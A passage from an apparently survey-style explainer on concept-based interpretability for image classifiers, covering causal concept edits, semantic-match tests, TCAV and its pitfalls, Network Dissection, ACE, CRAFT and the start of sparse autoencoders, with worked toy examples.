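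Here f(I) is the output for an image I, and E is the average over images. The term do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image without changing anything else, and do(C = 0) means removing it. Comparing photographs that already contain cars with photographs that don't can give a different result. If bicycles usually appear near cars, the photographs with cars will get higher scores for "bicycle" even from a network that ignores cars. Editing the cars out wouldn't change that network's scores, so the causal effect would correctly be zero.

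Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on drawings of a single bar, which a network had to label as horizontal or vertical. In the training pictures, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical ones were green, so the network could have relied on colour. When they redrew each bar in the other colour and changed nothing else, the network's answers stayed the same, so the effect of colour was zero. Yet TCAV, a method that looks for concepts in a network's activations, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. The correlation in the pictures apparently misled TCAV even though it had access to the network's internals, so other model-centric methods may be misled in the same way.

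Photographs are harder to redraw than bars. Testing whether a classifier for "doctor" depends on the person's sex would require replacing each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues approximated such edits with a generative model, a network that produces new images, which they trained on the classifier's own training pictures. But this model can learn the same correlations as the classifier. If cars and bicycles appear together in its training pictures, it may also draw a car when asked for a bicycle. RoentMod, for example, was supposed to add only fluid to X-rays but also enlarged the heart in most of them.

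### Grey hair and glasses

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, applied the same approach to faces. They used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes, and trained a ResNet50 network to classify people as young or old. An image generator called StarGAN then altered chosen attributes in each photograph. Their measure is the probability of sufficiency, which for grey hair is

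P(new label is "old" after adding grey hair | no grey hair before, old label "young")

This measure is the share of people without grey hair, among those the network classified as young, that it would reclassify as old if their hair were grey. It was 0.318 for grey hair and 0.002 for glasses, so glasses alone almost never changed the decision. The figure for grey hair was 0.580 among men and 0.181 among women, a difference that matters when checking the network for bias.

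Bjøru and colleagues also made Grad-CAM heatmaps for two of the faces. One highlighted a man's chin and the other the area around a woman's eyes, but neither showed what about the chin or the eyes suggested youth. The probability of sufficiency is more useful and can be explained in plain words, but its reliability depends on the quality of the edits. The generated faces with grey hair were of poorer quality than the others, and they accept that this may have contributed to the change in the network's prediction for one man.

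Attributes also influence one another. An older person is more likely to have grey hair and glasses, so Bjøru and colleagues built a causal model, a diagram of which attributes affect which, and let a change in age carry over to hair and glasses. For one woman in the collection, the probability that making her old would change the label was 0.121 with the causal model and 0 when they changed her age but not her hair or glasses. The first figure describes what the network would probably do if she were older, while the second is closer to measuring its reliance on age.

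### Where the candidates and the edits come from

All of these tests need a list of candidate properties in advance. Burgert and colleagues tested shape, texture and colour, so their results could not have revealed that a network relied on a watermark. Bjøru and colleagues chose the attributes that correlated most with the label. They warn against choosing attributes by what a classifier ought to use, since that could hide the behaviour one wants to discover.

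The tests also need edits that change only one property, and better image generators are making this easier. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generator with built-in named concepts that a user can switch on or off one at a time, leaving most of the picture unchanged.

*Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) automates the list as well. In its pipeline, a model that handles both images and text proposes the concepts and the causal links between them, and an image generator makes the edits. So far, the pipeline has been demonstrated on only a small number of generated pictures. An automatic list is longer than one a person would write, but it still contains only things someone might mention when describing the picture, and a classifier may depend on something no one would mention. When the pipeline changes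 one concept, it also changes the concepts that depend on it, as Bjøru and colleagues did with age, so its edits don't isolate a property either.

### Testing what people read into a heatmap

The semantic match approach, an explainer-centred method that Cinà and colleagues first proposed for healthcare, tests whether a person's description of a heatmap is accurate. It compares the inputs for which the model produces that heatmap with the inputs to which the description, such as "dog's head", applies. There is a semantic match if the two sets of inputs are the same. If some picture without a dog's head produces the same heatmap, "dog's head" is a bad description.

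We can therefore test any translation by checking whether every input with a similar explanation fits the words, and whether every input that fits the words has a similar explanation. The earlier example of the dog's tail used both checks. Someone who looks at a few convincing heatmaps has partly done the first check and has not done the second.

In their later paper, Cinà and colleagues turned the questions into measurements. The user states a hypothesis θ of the form "if A, then B", where A is a condition on the input and B is a condition on the explanation. For a network that classifies road scenes as dangerous or not, A might be "the picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing", and B "at least 80 percent of the importance falls on the crossing". The user also chooses a distance d between explanations. If the hypothesis concerns the share of importance on an object, two explanations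 that place 40 percent and 10 percent there are 0.3 apart.

Coherence measures whether the explanations resemble a reference explanation e_c that satisfies the hypothesis:

MD(θ, e_c) = median of d(eᵢ, e_c) over the inputs i

A small median distance means that most explanations are close to the reference. Discrimination measures whether closeness to the reference separates explanations that satisfy the hypothesis from those that do not. It is the AUROC from the first section, here

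AUROC = P(d(eᵢ, e_c) < d(eⱼ, e_c))

where i is a random input that satisfies the hypothesis and j a random one that does not.

The results depend on the chosen distance. In Cinà and colleagues' test on an artificial three-column table, the hypothesis did not involve the second column, but the first distance they tried included it. Leaving that column out lowered the median distance from 0.20 to 0.09 and the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.92.

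### Red squares and first sentences

Cinà and colleagues tried the method on MALeViC, a collection of artificial pictures with four to nine coloured shapes. Their network classified the only red shape as big or small compared with the others. The rule that generated the labels uses only the areas of the red shape, the largest shape and the smallest shape. The network was right 91.5 percent of the time, so one would expect SHAP to give these shapes most of the importance.

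The red shape received only a small share of the attribution in all the explanations, and the three relevant shapes together tended to receive less than half. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network relied on spurious correlations. Without a systematic test, a user who saw one heatmap with a bright red square might easily have believed the opposite.

The conclusion may still be too strong. The empty pixels around a small square show where the square ends, so a network that uses size correctly could still give importance to the background. The two measures also barely distinguished between the hypotheses. "At least 10 percent of the importance is on the red shape" scored well, and so did "less than 5 percent is on the red shape and the prediction is correct", although no picture can satisfy both. Nearly all the shares were small and therefore close together, which keeps the median distance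 low for either hypothesis. A high AUROC is not surprising either, since the distance uses the same share that defines the hypothesis. Enlarging the red shape and watching the output would have tested more directly whether the network uses its size.

The experiment with question-answering models is more convincing because Cinà and colleagues knew what to expect. They trained two copies of BERT, a language model, to find the answer to a question in a short text. They trained the first copy only on texts with the answer in the first sentence, and it did poorly when the answer was elsewhere. They trained the second on texts with answers spread evenly over the sentences. SHAP consistently gave the first sentence around half of the importance or more for the first copy. For the second copy, that share was most often between 10 and 20 percent, and it was high mainly when the first sentence contained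 the answer.

The semantic match measures correctly distinguished the two models, but the bias they detected was toward a particular position in the text. A saliency map can show that kind of bias, so a network that relies more on texture than on shape would have been a harder test.

### Tables and their columns

Cinà and colleagues argue that the problem mostly does not arise with tabular data, because each SHAP score belongs to a column whose meaning a clinician already knows. Pacmed Critical, a tool that Amsterdam University Medical Center uses to predict complications after intensive care, shows doctors which of a patient's values raise or lower the estimated risk. A doctor who knows that medication caused a high blood pressure reading can discount that reading.

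This claim is reasonable but narrow. It covers only single columns, and Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern across several columns needs the same test as a pattern of pixels. Knowing which column a score belongs to also doesn't establish what the score implies about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to columns as well as pixels, so a high SHAP score for blood pressure doesn't guarantee that a slightly different reading would change the prediction.

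In both papers, Cinà and colleagues state that their approach assumes that explanations are faithful to the model. If SHAP misrepresents a network in the same way on every picture, a hypothesis can match the explanations perfectly and still be false of the network. Semantic match therefore addresses the confirmation objection but not the faithfulness objection.

### Heatmaps with names

Another way to improve an explanation is to build it from named concepts, as *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) does with heatmaps. A language model first lists visual attributes for each label, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation model, which outlines whatever a phrase describes, then searches the pictures for these attributes, and ConEx drops any that the segmentation model rarely finds. For each remaining attribute, ConEx computes a concept vector by averaging the classifier's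 activations over 100 image segments that show the attribute and subtracting the average over 100 segments that show other attributes.

For a new picture, ConEx uses the vector to locate the attribute and combines this with an ordinary relevance map. To see how much the attribute k matters for a label, it blanks out the area and records the relative drop in the label's probability p:

w = (p(x) − p(x without k)) / p(x)

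If blanking the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak's weight is 0.25. The final heatmap is the weighted sum of all the attribute maps. ConEx is partly model-centric because it uses activations and concept vectors, but its result is still a heatmap, with a label for each part.

ConEx did slightly better than the best ordinary saliency method on the usual tests, in which researchers reveal or delete the most important pixels first. On ImageNet with ResNet50, it scored 59.1 against 58.0 for revealing pixels (higher is better) and 8.5 against 9.5 for deleting them (lower is better). In a study with 58 people, participants matched a highlighted concept to the right explanation 72 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the better of two older concept methods.

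These improvements help the reader of a heatmap, but the name can suggest more than the calculation shows. Blanking out a beak, like blacking out a patch of fur, removes its colour and shape together, so the weight would be the same whether the network responded to the yellow or to the curve. The attributes on the list are also the ones people would expect to matter for a hornbill. The list is unlikely to include a photographer's watermark, and a network that relied on one would still get an explanation in terms of beaks and feathers.

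### When explanations agree

If no one knows the right explanation, agreement between several explanations may be the best substitute. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, take this idea from the philosophy of science, where a result is more credible if methods with different weaknesses all produce it. They ask for two kinds of consistency.

The first, explanatory robustness, compares different methods that aim to explain the same thing. Let X(z) and Y(z) be the explanations that two methods give for a case z, which is an input together with the model's output. Then

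d(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < ε

where φ converts the second explanation into the format of the first, and ε is the largest difference one is willing to tolerate. The methods must also disagree where they should, on cases that are clearly different. Otherwise their agreement might only mean that they produce much the same picture for everything.

The second, explanation method robustness, applies to each method by itself and comes first. A method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones:

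if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the second line, since two different cases can sometimes deserve the same explanation. The same conditions apply to whole models. Several maps in the previous section violate the second line, including the pair for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" and those that hardly changed when a network's weights were randomized. Schuster and Boge also cite work in which the methods SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

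These criteria are useful for rejecting explanations but much weaker as grounds for accepting one, because methods can share a mistake. For example, gradient times input and integrated gradients agree at (1, 0), but neither can tell the two-pixel models apart there. They would fail the second condition, because they produce the same map for different models. But two methods that both reported (1, −1) for Model A and (1, 1) for Model B, which is the wrong way round, would always be wrong and still meet every condition, because they agree with each other, give the same result every time, and distinguish the two models.

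Schuster and Boge regard consistency as necessary but not sufficient for trust, and they note that nobody has yet measured how often consistent explanations are correct. Measuring this would require models for which the right explanation is known.

### Properties from outside the model

In both approaches, the candidate property comes from outside the model. Someone has to think of grey hair before StarGAN can add it, and someone has to suspect that the first sentence matters before a semantic match test can confirm it. If the suspicion is right, editing the input gives the best evidence of reliance covered in this section, and a model-centric method that contradicts a clean edit is probably wrong. But neither approach can detect that the right property is missing from the list.

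Neither approach shows how the model gets from the input to the decision. This matters when a test covers too few inputs. For example, testing only pictures with a black right-hand pixel cannot distinguish the two-pixel models, but inspecting their output weights does. The hidden neurons in real networks aren't labelled, so a person looking inside for stripes or grey hair first needs a way to recognise those properties in the neurons.

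## Can a property we already have in mind be found inside the model?

One way to look for stripes inside a network is to run it on pictures in which people have marked the striped areas, then check whether any neuron is active in the same areas. If none is, a combination of many neurons may still represent the stripes. Both searches show where in the network the property can be read, but neither examines the output. TCAV, the method that overstated the influence of colour in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with red and green bars, also measures how the output depends on that part of the network.

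### Matching neurons to marked areas

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) searches convolutional networks for labelled concepts one filter at a time, treating each filter as a neuron whose feature map shows where it is active. The concepts come from a dataset called Broden, which combines several image collections and has labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to object parts and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to exact pixels.

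For each filter k, the method finds the activation level that the filter exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all pictures. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the picture and keeps the area above that level, which gives a mask Mₖ. It then compares the mask with the area L that people labelled with a given concept:

overlap = |Mₖ ∩ L| / |Mₖ ∪ L|

The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both areas, and the denominator counts those that lie in at least one. Both counts are summed over all pictures. If a filter marks 100 pixels, people marked 100 pixels as "lamp", and 50 pixels are in both sets, the overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33. The filter gets the name of the concept it overlaps most, if that overlap exceeds 0.04.

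That is a low standard, so Bau and colleagues had people check the names given to filters in a network trained to recognise scenes, using only filters that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic names, compared with 91 percent of names that other people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37 percent of the automatic names, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns there. A filter can't get the right name if Broden has no word for what it responds to.

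The property may also not belong to any single neuron. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 activations at each position of the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those activations. This loses no information, because the next layer can undo the mixing, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching filter fell by 80 percent. The original neurons are therefore more meaningful than random combinations, but a network could make exactly the same decisions with far fewer neurons that match a concept. In the two-pixel example, a model with the hidden layer (p1, p2) that adds up both entries has no neuron for brightness, yet it gives the same output as Model A for every picture.

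### Reading a property from many neurons

A linear probe would find brightness in that model, because it can combine neurons. To build one for stripes, a researcher runs pictures with and without stripes through the network, records the activations h in one layer, and trains a classifier that answers "striped" when

w · h + b > 0

Training changes only the probe's weights w and constant b, while the network stays fixed. If the probe does well on new pictures, the layer encodes stripes in a form that can be detected with a weighted sum.

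Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* why the probe has to be so simple. A powerful enough probe would find stripes even in a network that just copied its input. If a linear probe finds them, the network must already have done most of the processing needed to detect them.

However, no probe on the hidden layer can tell Models A and B apart, because they share that layer. To distinguish them, we have to look at what each model computes after it.

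### Testing with concept vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to look inside a model for a property the user already has in mind. Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's label "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. The method runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations.

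The classifier draws a flat boundary between the groups. The vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept vector v, which the method scales to length 1. For each picture x of a zebra, it then computes the directional derivative

D(x) = ∂S/∂h · v

where S is the score for "zebra" and ∂S/∂h is its gradient with respect to the layer's activations. D(x) is the rate at which the score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the striped direction. A gradient map gives such a rate for every pixel, while TCAV gives one for a property with a name. The TCAV score summarises the whole class:

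TCAV score = share of zebra pictures with D(x) > 0

Any two groups of pictures produce some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. For zebras, "dotted" scored high in one layer of an image classifier but failed the test. Among the results that passed, "striped" always scored highest.

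Except in a check with planted captions, there were no known correct answers to compare these results with, but some were informative. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of moderate cases had a fairly high score for the grade "mild", and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. A heatmap would not have identified the aneurysms as the reason. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight for the grade "mild".

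### Three sets of bright pictures

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) offers a shortcut for calculating the concept vector. It averages the activations of the example pictures, subtracts the average over all the pictures, and scales the result to length 1. This was up to 63.6 times faster than training the usual classifier. Both methods find the same direction under strong assumptions, including that the activations in each group follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction.

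In the two-pixel models, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden layer is (1, 0) for Model A and (0, 1) for Model B. To test for brightness, we can use the all-white picture (1, 1) as the example and the all-black picture (0, 0) for comparison. Their activations are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so the concept vector is (1, 0). The derivative along it is 1 for A and 0 for B, which is correct. The other rows of the table use different examples of a bright picture.

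| Example | Comparison | Concept vector | Derivative in A | Derivative in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.707, −0.707) | 0.707 | −0.707 |

In the second row, every picture has a black right-hand pixel, so brightness and contrast rise together and the vector becomes (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two. The derivative is 0.707 and the TCAV score is 1 in both models, so the test no longer distinguishes the models. The test is also wrong in the third row, where it suggests that brightness lowers B's output.

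The vector captures everything that differs on average between the two groups of pictures, whatever the user calls it. The significance test can't detect this, because new pictures with a black right-hand pixel would give the same vector every time. A similar problem probably arose with Goyal and colleagues' bars. Most of the red bars were horizontal, so a vector for "red" could easily have pointed partly towards "horizontal".

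### Horses and pool tables

In real networks, the choice of example pictures can greatly affect the explanation. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier twice, using labelled pictures from two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. They used Network Dissection to name 123 neurons, and 60 of them received very different names with the two datasets. One neuron was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

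They also computed concept vectors for 32 concepts with each collection and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was below 0.1, yet the vectors classified their concepts well, with a mean AUROC above 0.85. When a layer has hundreds of neurons, many different directions can separate the same two groups, so good accuracy does not show that a vector is the right one. There is little reason to expect the derivatives along two such vectors to agree.

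Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data, and only concepts that are easy to learn. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers and bathtubs, all of which were harder for a classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network first recognises a toilet and then infers the room. The comparison is rough, though, because the object classifiers used activations from a different network.

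Resemblance to the training data doesn't help if properties also occur together there. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on artificial pictures in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave high scores to stripes and triangles, but also to red. The network found all 2,374 pictures with striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably didn't use the colour. This is reasonable evidence but not proof. Because only triangles were red, the network could have counted red as extra evidence of a triangle without making a mistake.

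The choice of pictures without the concept also affects the results. Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier for medical signs such as regular and irregular blood vessels. When the comparison pictures were random, these signs were hard to detect, with accuracies of 50 to 65 percent. Using pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign raised accuracy to 60 to 75 percent. But the vector for regular vessels was then most similar to the one for irregular vessels, probably because both came from the same comparison pictures. They concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores. They advise checking in advance that related concepts have similar vectors and opposite ones do not.

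### Dividing up the credit

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing all the candidate properties together, because testing them one at a time gives misleading results when they are correlated. ICON measures how much a layer's activations vary over a set of pictures and divides this variation among the candidate properties and the correct label. When two properties overlap, the stronger one gets the shared part. ICON also reports the unexplained variation, which can warn the user that a property is missing from the list.

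Researchers tested ICON on a skin-cancer network that had never seen a certain microscope artefact in training. They added the artefact to more and more of the melanoma pictures used to examine the network. A linear probe attributed up to 12 percent of the total importance to the artefact, while ICON's figure stayed below 1 percent in the last two layers. In networks that had learned to use the artefact as a shortcut, ICON's figure for the final score rose to as much as 43 percent.

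ICON also followed the artefact through the layers. The early layers encoded it in both a clean network and one with the shortcut, but only the network with the shortcut still encoded it in the final score. Following a property through the layers is more informative than using a single probe, but ICON's rule for shared variation is still a guess, because a network may use the weaker of two correlated properties. On simulated pictures with known importances, ICON's error in the second-to-last layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative.

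### Foxes in front of machines

Photographs of wild animals usually have plants in the background, so a concept vector for "fox" may encode the plants as well as the fox. Schwalbe and colleagues tested this using vectors that mark where a concept appears in an image. For more than 50 concepts in seven networks, they cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto new scenes, and measured how much the marked area overlapped the object.

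Machinery was a difficult background for most concepts. For a red fox, the overlap was 15 to 16 percent lower there than on an average background. Schwalbe and colleagues are most worried about roads, where a missed animal could be dangerous, but the fox's overlap was only 1 to 2 percent lower on roads. The drop was larger for some urban objects, such as street signs, at 5 to 10 percent.

Retraining the vectors on objects pasted onto random backgrounds improved their performance on unfamiliar backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. One new background per picture was enough. If a vector still fails on roads after this training, the problem may be in the network's activations rather than in the example pictures.

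### Layers that disagree

The user of TCAV has to choose which layer of the network to test. Nicolson and colleagues found that this choice can reverse the result. For the class "solid red squares" in their artificial images, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in another. Probes could identify the shapes from every layer with over 93 percent accuracy, so poor encoding of shapes does not explain the reversal.

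To see how common this is, they gave each concept-class pair a score of 1 if all layers agreed on the direction of the concept's influence and 0 if the layers split evenly. The average score was 0.841 for the artificial pictures and 0.868 for a ResNet50 network trained on ImageNet. Even splits were rare, but 23 percent of the scores for the artificial pictures and 14 percent of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower.

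Part of the reason is mathematical. Adding a vector to one layer's activations usually changes a later layer's activations by a different amount for each picture, because the layers in between are not linear. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a fixed vector in the later layer can have the same effect for every picture only if the computation in between has a very special form, which they consider unlikely in practice. "Striped" in one layer and "striped" in the next are therefore slightly different properties. They recommend testing several layers, because a result is more credible when the layers agree, but TCAV provides no way to tell which layer to trust when the results conflict. In the melanoma classifier, a ruler in the picture seemed to raise the score for cancer in one layer and lower it in another, and the two probes differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

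### Scores near zero

TCAV counts only whether a derivative is positive, so when the true value is close to zero, a small error in the vector can greatly change the score. Model B ignores brightness, so its derivative along (1, 0) is exactly 0. If the example pictures are slightly unbalanced and give the vector (1, 0.01) instead, the derivative is 0.01 for every picture and the TCAV score is 1, whereas the vector (1, −0.01) gives a score of 0.

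*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that collecting more examples may not help, because even though the vector becomes more accurate, a tiny remaining error can still flip the sign. Kim and colleagues average over many runs, which brings the score closer to 0.5, but dividing the examples among many vectors makes each vector less accurate.

Schnoor and colleagues use all the examples for one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one:

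α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α · D(x))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. α sets how steeply it rises. With α = 1, the two vectors' derivatives of 0.01 and −0.01 give 0.504 and 0.496, so both results now correctly suggest that brightness has almost no influence on Model B. For one choice of α, the result for a picture is the probability that the true derivative is positive. Using Φ makes the score more stable, but it can't correct a vector that points towards the wrong property.

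### Neurons that respond to something missing

So far, we have looked for places that become active when a property is present. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that a neuron can also respond to the absence of a property, which they define as adding the property lowering the neuron's activation. This needs only a negative weight on whatever detects the property and some other input that keeps the neuron active. In the two-pixel models, for example, a light left-hand pixel activates the contrast neuron, p1 − p2, and light in the right-hand pixel suppresses it.

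Such neurons are useful for telling similar classes apart. A network can recognise an Irish setter partly by its own features and partly by the absence of other breeds' features. Network Dissection would miss the role of absent features, because it uses only the places where a neuron is most active. Ordinary saliency maps usually miss it too, because they can't highlight something that isn't in the image, such as a spaniel's snout in a picture of a setter.

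To measure how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most activated each neuron in the last layer before the classifier and pasted a small patch into a corner of each picture. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. It fell to 0.94 with patches from the pictures that activated the neuron least. In ResNet50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.03. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where a random patch lowered the average from −0.14 to −0.18 and patches from the least-activating pictures lowered it to −0.24.

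Both of their fixes use existing tools in a new way. One is to look at the pictures that activate a neuron least, not only those that activate it most. The other is to compute saliency maps for a label on pictures of other classes. For example, a map for "Irish setter" on a photograph of a spaniel can show which parts of the photograph count against that label.

Hesse and colleagues trained a network on skin photographs in which they had added a colourful patch to every harmless lesion, and the network learned to rely on the patch. They then used a common remedy, which penalises the network in training if the patch contributes to the label "harmless". But the network could still treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. When they put patches on the malignant lesions instead, it recognised only 17 percent of them. Also penalising the network for using the patch's absence raised this to only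 43 percent.

### Encoding and local sensitivity

Even with perfect example pictures, a probe shows only that a layer encodes a property. TCAV's derivative also depends on what the network does after that layer, so with well-chosen pictures TCAV can distinguish Models A and B. But the derivative describes a very small step from the activations of the pictures tested, so it measures local sensitivity, which can differ from how much the model relies on the property.

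Suppose s measures how much a picture looks like a spaniel's snout, and a later neuron outputs max(0, s − 1), which the network subtracts from the score for "Irish setter". In a typical picture of a setter, s is 0, so the neuron is off and stays off if s rises slightly. The derivative of the score with respect to s is therefore 0 for every such picture, and TCAV finds no influence. But raising s to 3 would lower the score by 2, so the network relies on the absence of the snout.

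A derivative can also describe a step that no picture could produce. The black picture (0, 0) has activations (0, 0), and a step of 0.1 towards contrast leads to (0, 0.1). The pixels would then have to be 0.05 and −0.05, but a pixel can't be negative. Model B's derivative along contrast is still 1 at that point. The pixels are easy to work out in this small model, but in a deep network it is much harder to tell whether any real picture would produce the shifted activations, and so whether the derivative describes anything the network would ever do.

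## Can the model show us properties we had not thought of?

TCAV can test a network for stripes only after someone has thought of stripes and collected pictures of them. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, point out that there is no limit to the properties one might ask about, and that people may choose the wrong ones. They and others therefore use an algorithm to find patterns that recur in the network's activations, and people name the patterns afterwards.

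### Basketball and jerseys

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, ACE, starts with about 50 pictures of one class. It divides each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so the segments range from patches of texture to whole objects. It resizes each segment to the size of a full picture, runs it through the classifier and records the activations in a late layer. ACE then clusters segments with similar activations and drops the outliers. Each cluster is a candidate property, and its segments serve as the example pictures for a TCAV score.

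Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-v3 on 100 ImageNet classes. For "basketball", the most important property was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They looked through 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. Someone listing properties of "basketball" would probably have started with the ball and might never have thought of the jerseys.

The clusters also made sense to people. Thirty participants picked the odd one out among six images correctly 99 percent of the time with ACE's clusters and 97 percent of the time with hand-labelled properties. They agreed less about names. When asked to describe a cluster in one word, 56 percent on average gave the most common word or a synonym. A cluster of jerseys may reflect the fabric, the bright colours or the printed numbers, so a cluster, like a heatmap, can leave some doubt about which property the model is using.

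Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, object that ACE explains regions of the image more than concepts inside the network, because the algorithm that cuts up the images ignores what the network has learned. They add that a network trained on whole photographs may respond abnormally to an isolated piece. The first objection is fair for the cutting but less so for the grouping of pieces into clusters, which uses the network's activations. The cutting still limits what ACE can find, because no piece isolates a property of the whole image, such as its lightness. ACE also inherits TCAV's weaknesses, since it uses TCAV to rank the clusters.

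### Splitting activations into parts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for the parts in the activations themselves. They collect the pictures to which the network gives a certain label, including its mistakes, because they want to explain the network and not how people label pictures. They take rectangular crops of these pictures and record each crop's activations in one layer. With n crops and p neurons, this gives a table A with n rows and p columns. CRAFT then searches for two smaller tables whose product comes as close as possible to A:

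A ≈ UV, with no negative entries in U or V

Each row of V is a concept vector, a pattern of activation across the p neurons. Each row of U gives the amount of each pattern in one crop. Suppose V has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). A crop with activations (2, 3, 1) contains 2 units of the first pattern and 1 unit of the second. A crop can therefore have several properties at once, whereas ACE puts each piece into a single cluster. Because U and V have no negative entries, patterns can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognise. The method needs a layer without negative activations, and the factorisation generally has more than one solution.

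To rank the parts, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each one by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network on them. It repeats this many times and computes the total Sobol index of each part i:

Sᵢ = E[variance of the output when only part i varies] / total variance of the output

If a label's score is 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the two random numbers, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The index measures how much a part affects the score, but not whether it raises or lowers it. When Fel and colleagues removed or added parts in order of these indices, the output changed more steeply than when they ordered the parts by TCAV score.

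CRAFT can also show where a part appears in a picture. For a new picture, it keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of the parts that best reproduce the activations. A method such as Grad-CAM then makes a heatmap for the amount of one part instead of for the label's score. In one example, a ResNet50 network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced this to two parts, which Fel and colleagues interpret as "dirt" and "ski pants". People wear ski pants to shovel snow, but few would have thought to test whether they affect the "shovel" label.

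When a part seems to mix several unrelated things, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops where that part is strongest and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer. In a test with 37 non-experts, the share who could pick out an image that did not belong rose from 61 to 67 percent with this step.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new pictures. The table shows the accuracy of people who had seen explanations divided by the accuracy of people who had seen none, so 1 means no benefit.

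| | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most in the first task, where the network had a bias that people could discover. It did only slightly better than saliency maps in the leaf task, and in the fox task the explanations made people worse at predicting the network's decisions.

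In the thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel shows that these methods first find the parts and then estimate their importance, and that the second step implicitly uses the same techniques as saliency maps. Scoring parts instead of pixels helps with the location objection, but it doesn't make an unreliable importance score reliable. ACE and CRAFT also use only pictures of one class or label, so a spaniel's snout would rarely appear among the parts for "Irish setter", even though its absence helps a network recognise an Irish setter.

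### More properties than neurons

CRAFT describes a class with far fewer parts than the layer has neurons, while sparse autoencoders look for many more parts than neurons. The reason is a hypothesis about how networks store information, called superposition, which Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) describe in their survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. A layer with 500 neurons could reserve one neuron for each of 500 properties. If the network has to represent thousands, it can instead give each property a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. The directions overlap, so a single neuron takes part in several of them and responds to several unrelated properties. This causes little confusion as long as only a few properties are present at a time.

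A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns a layer's activations h into a longer list z, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from z:

z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is a direction in the layer, usually scaled to length 1, and the matching entry of z is the amount of it that is present. A direction together with its entry is a dictionary feature. Training leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts the autoencoder to lower the loss

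‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

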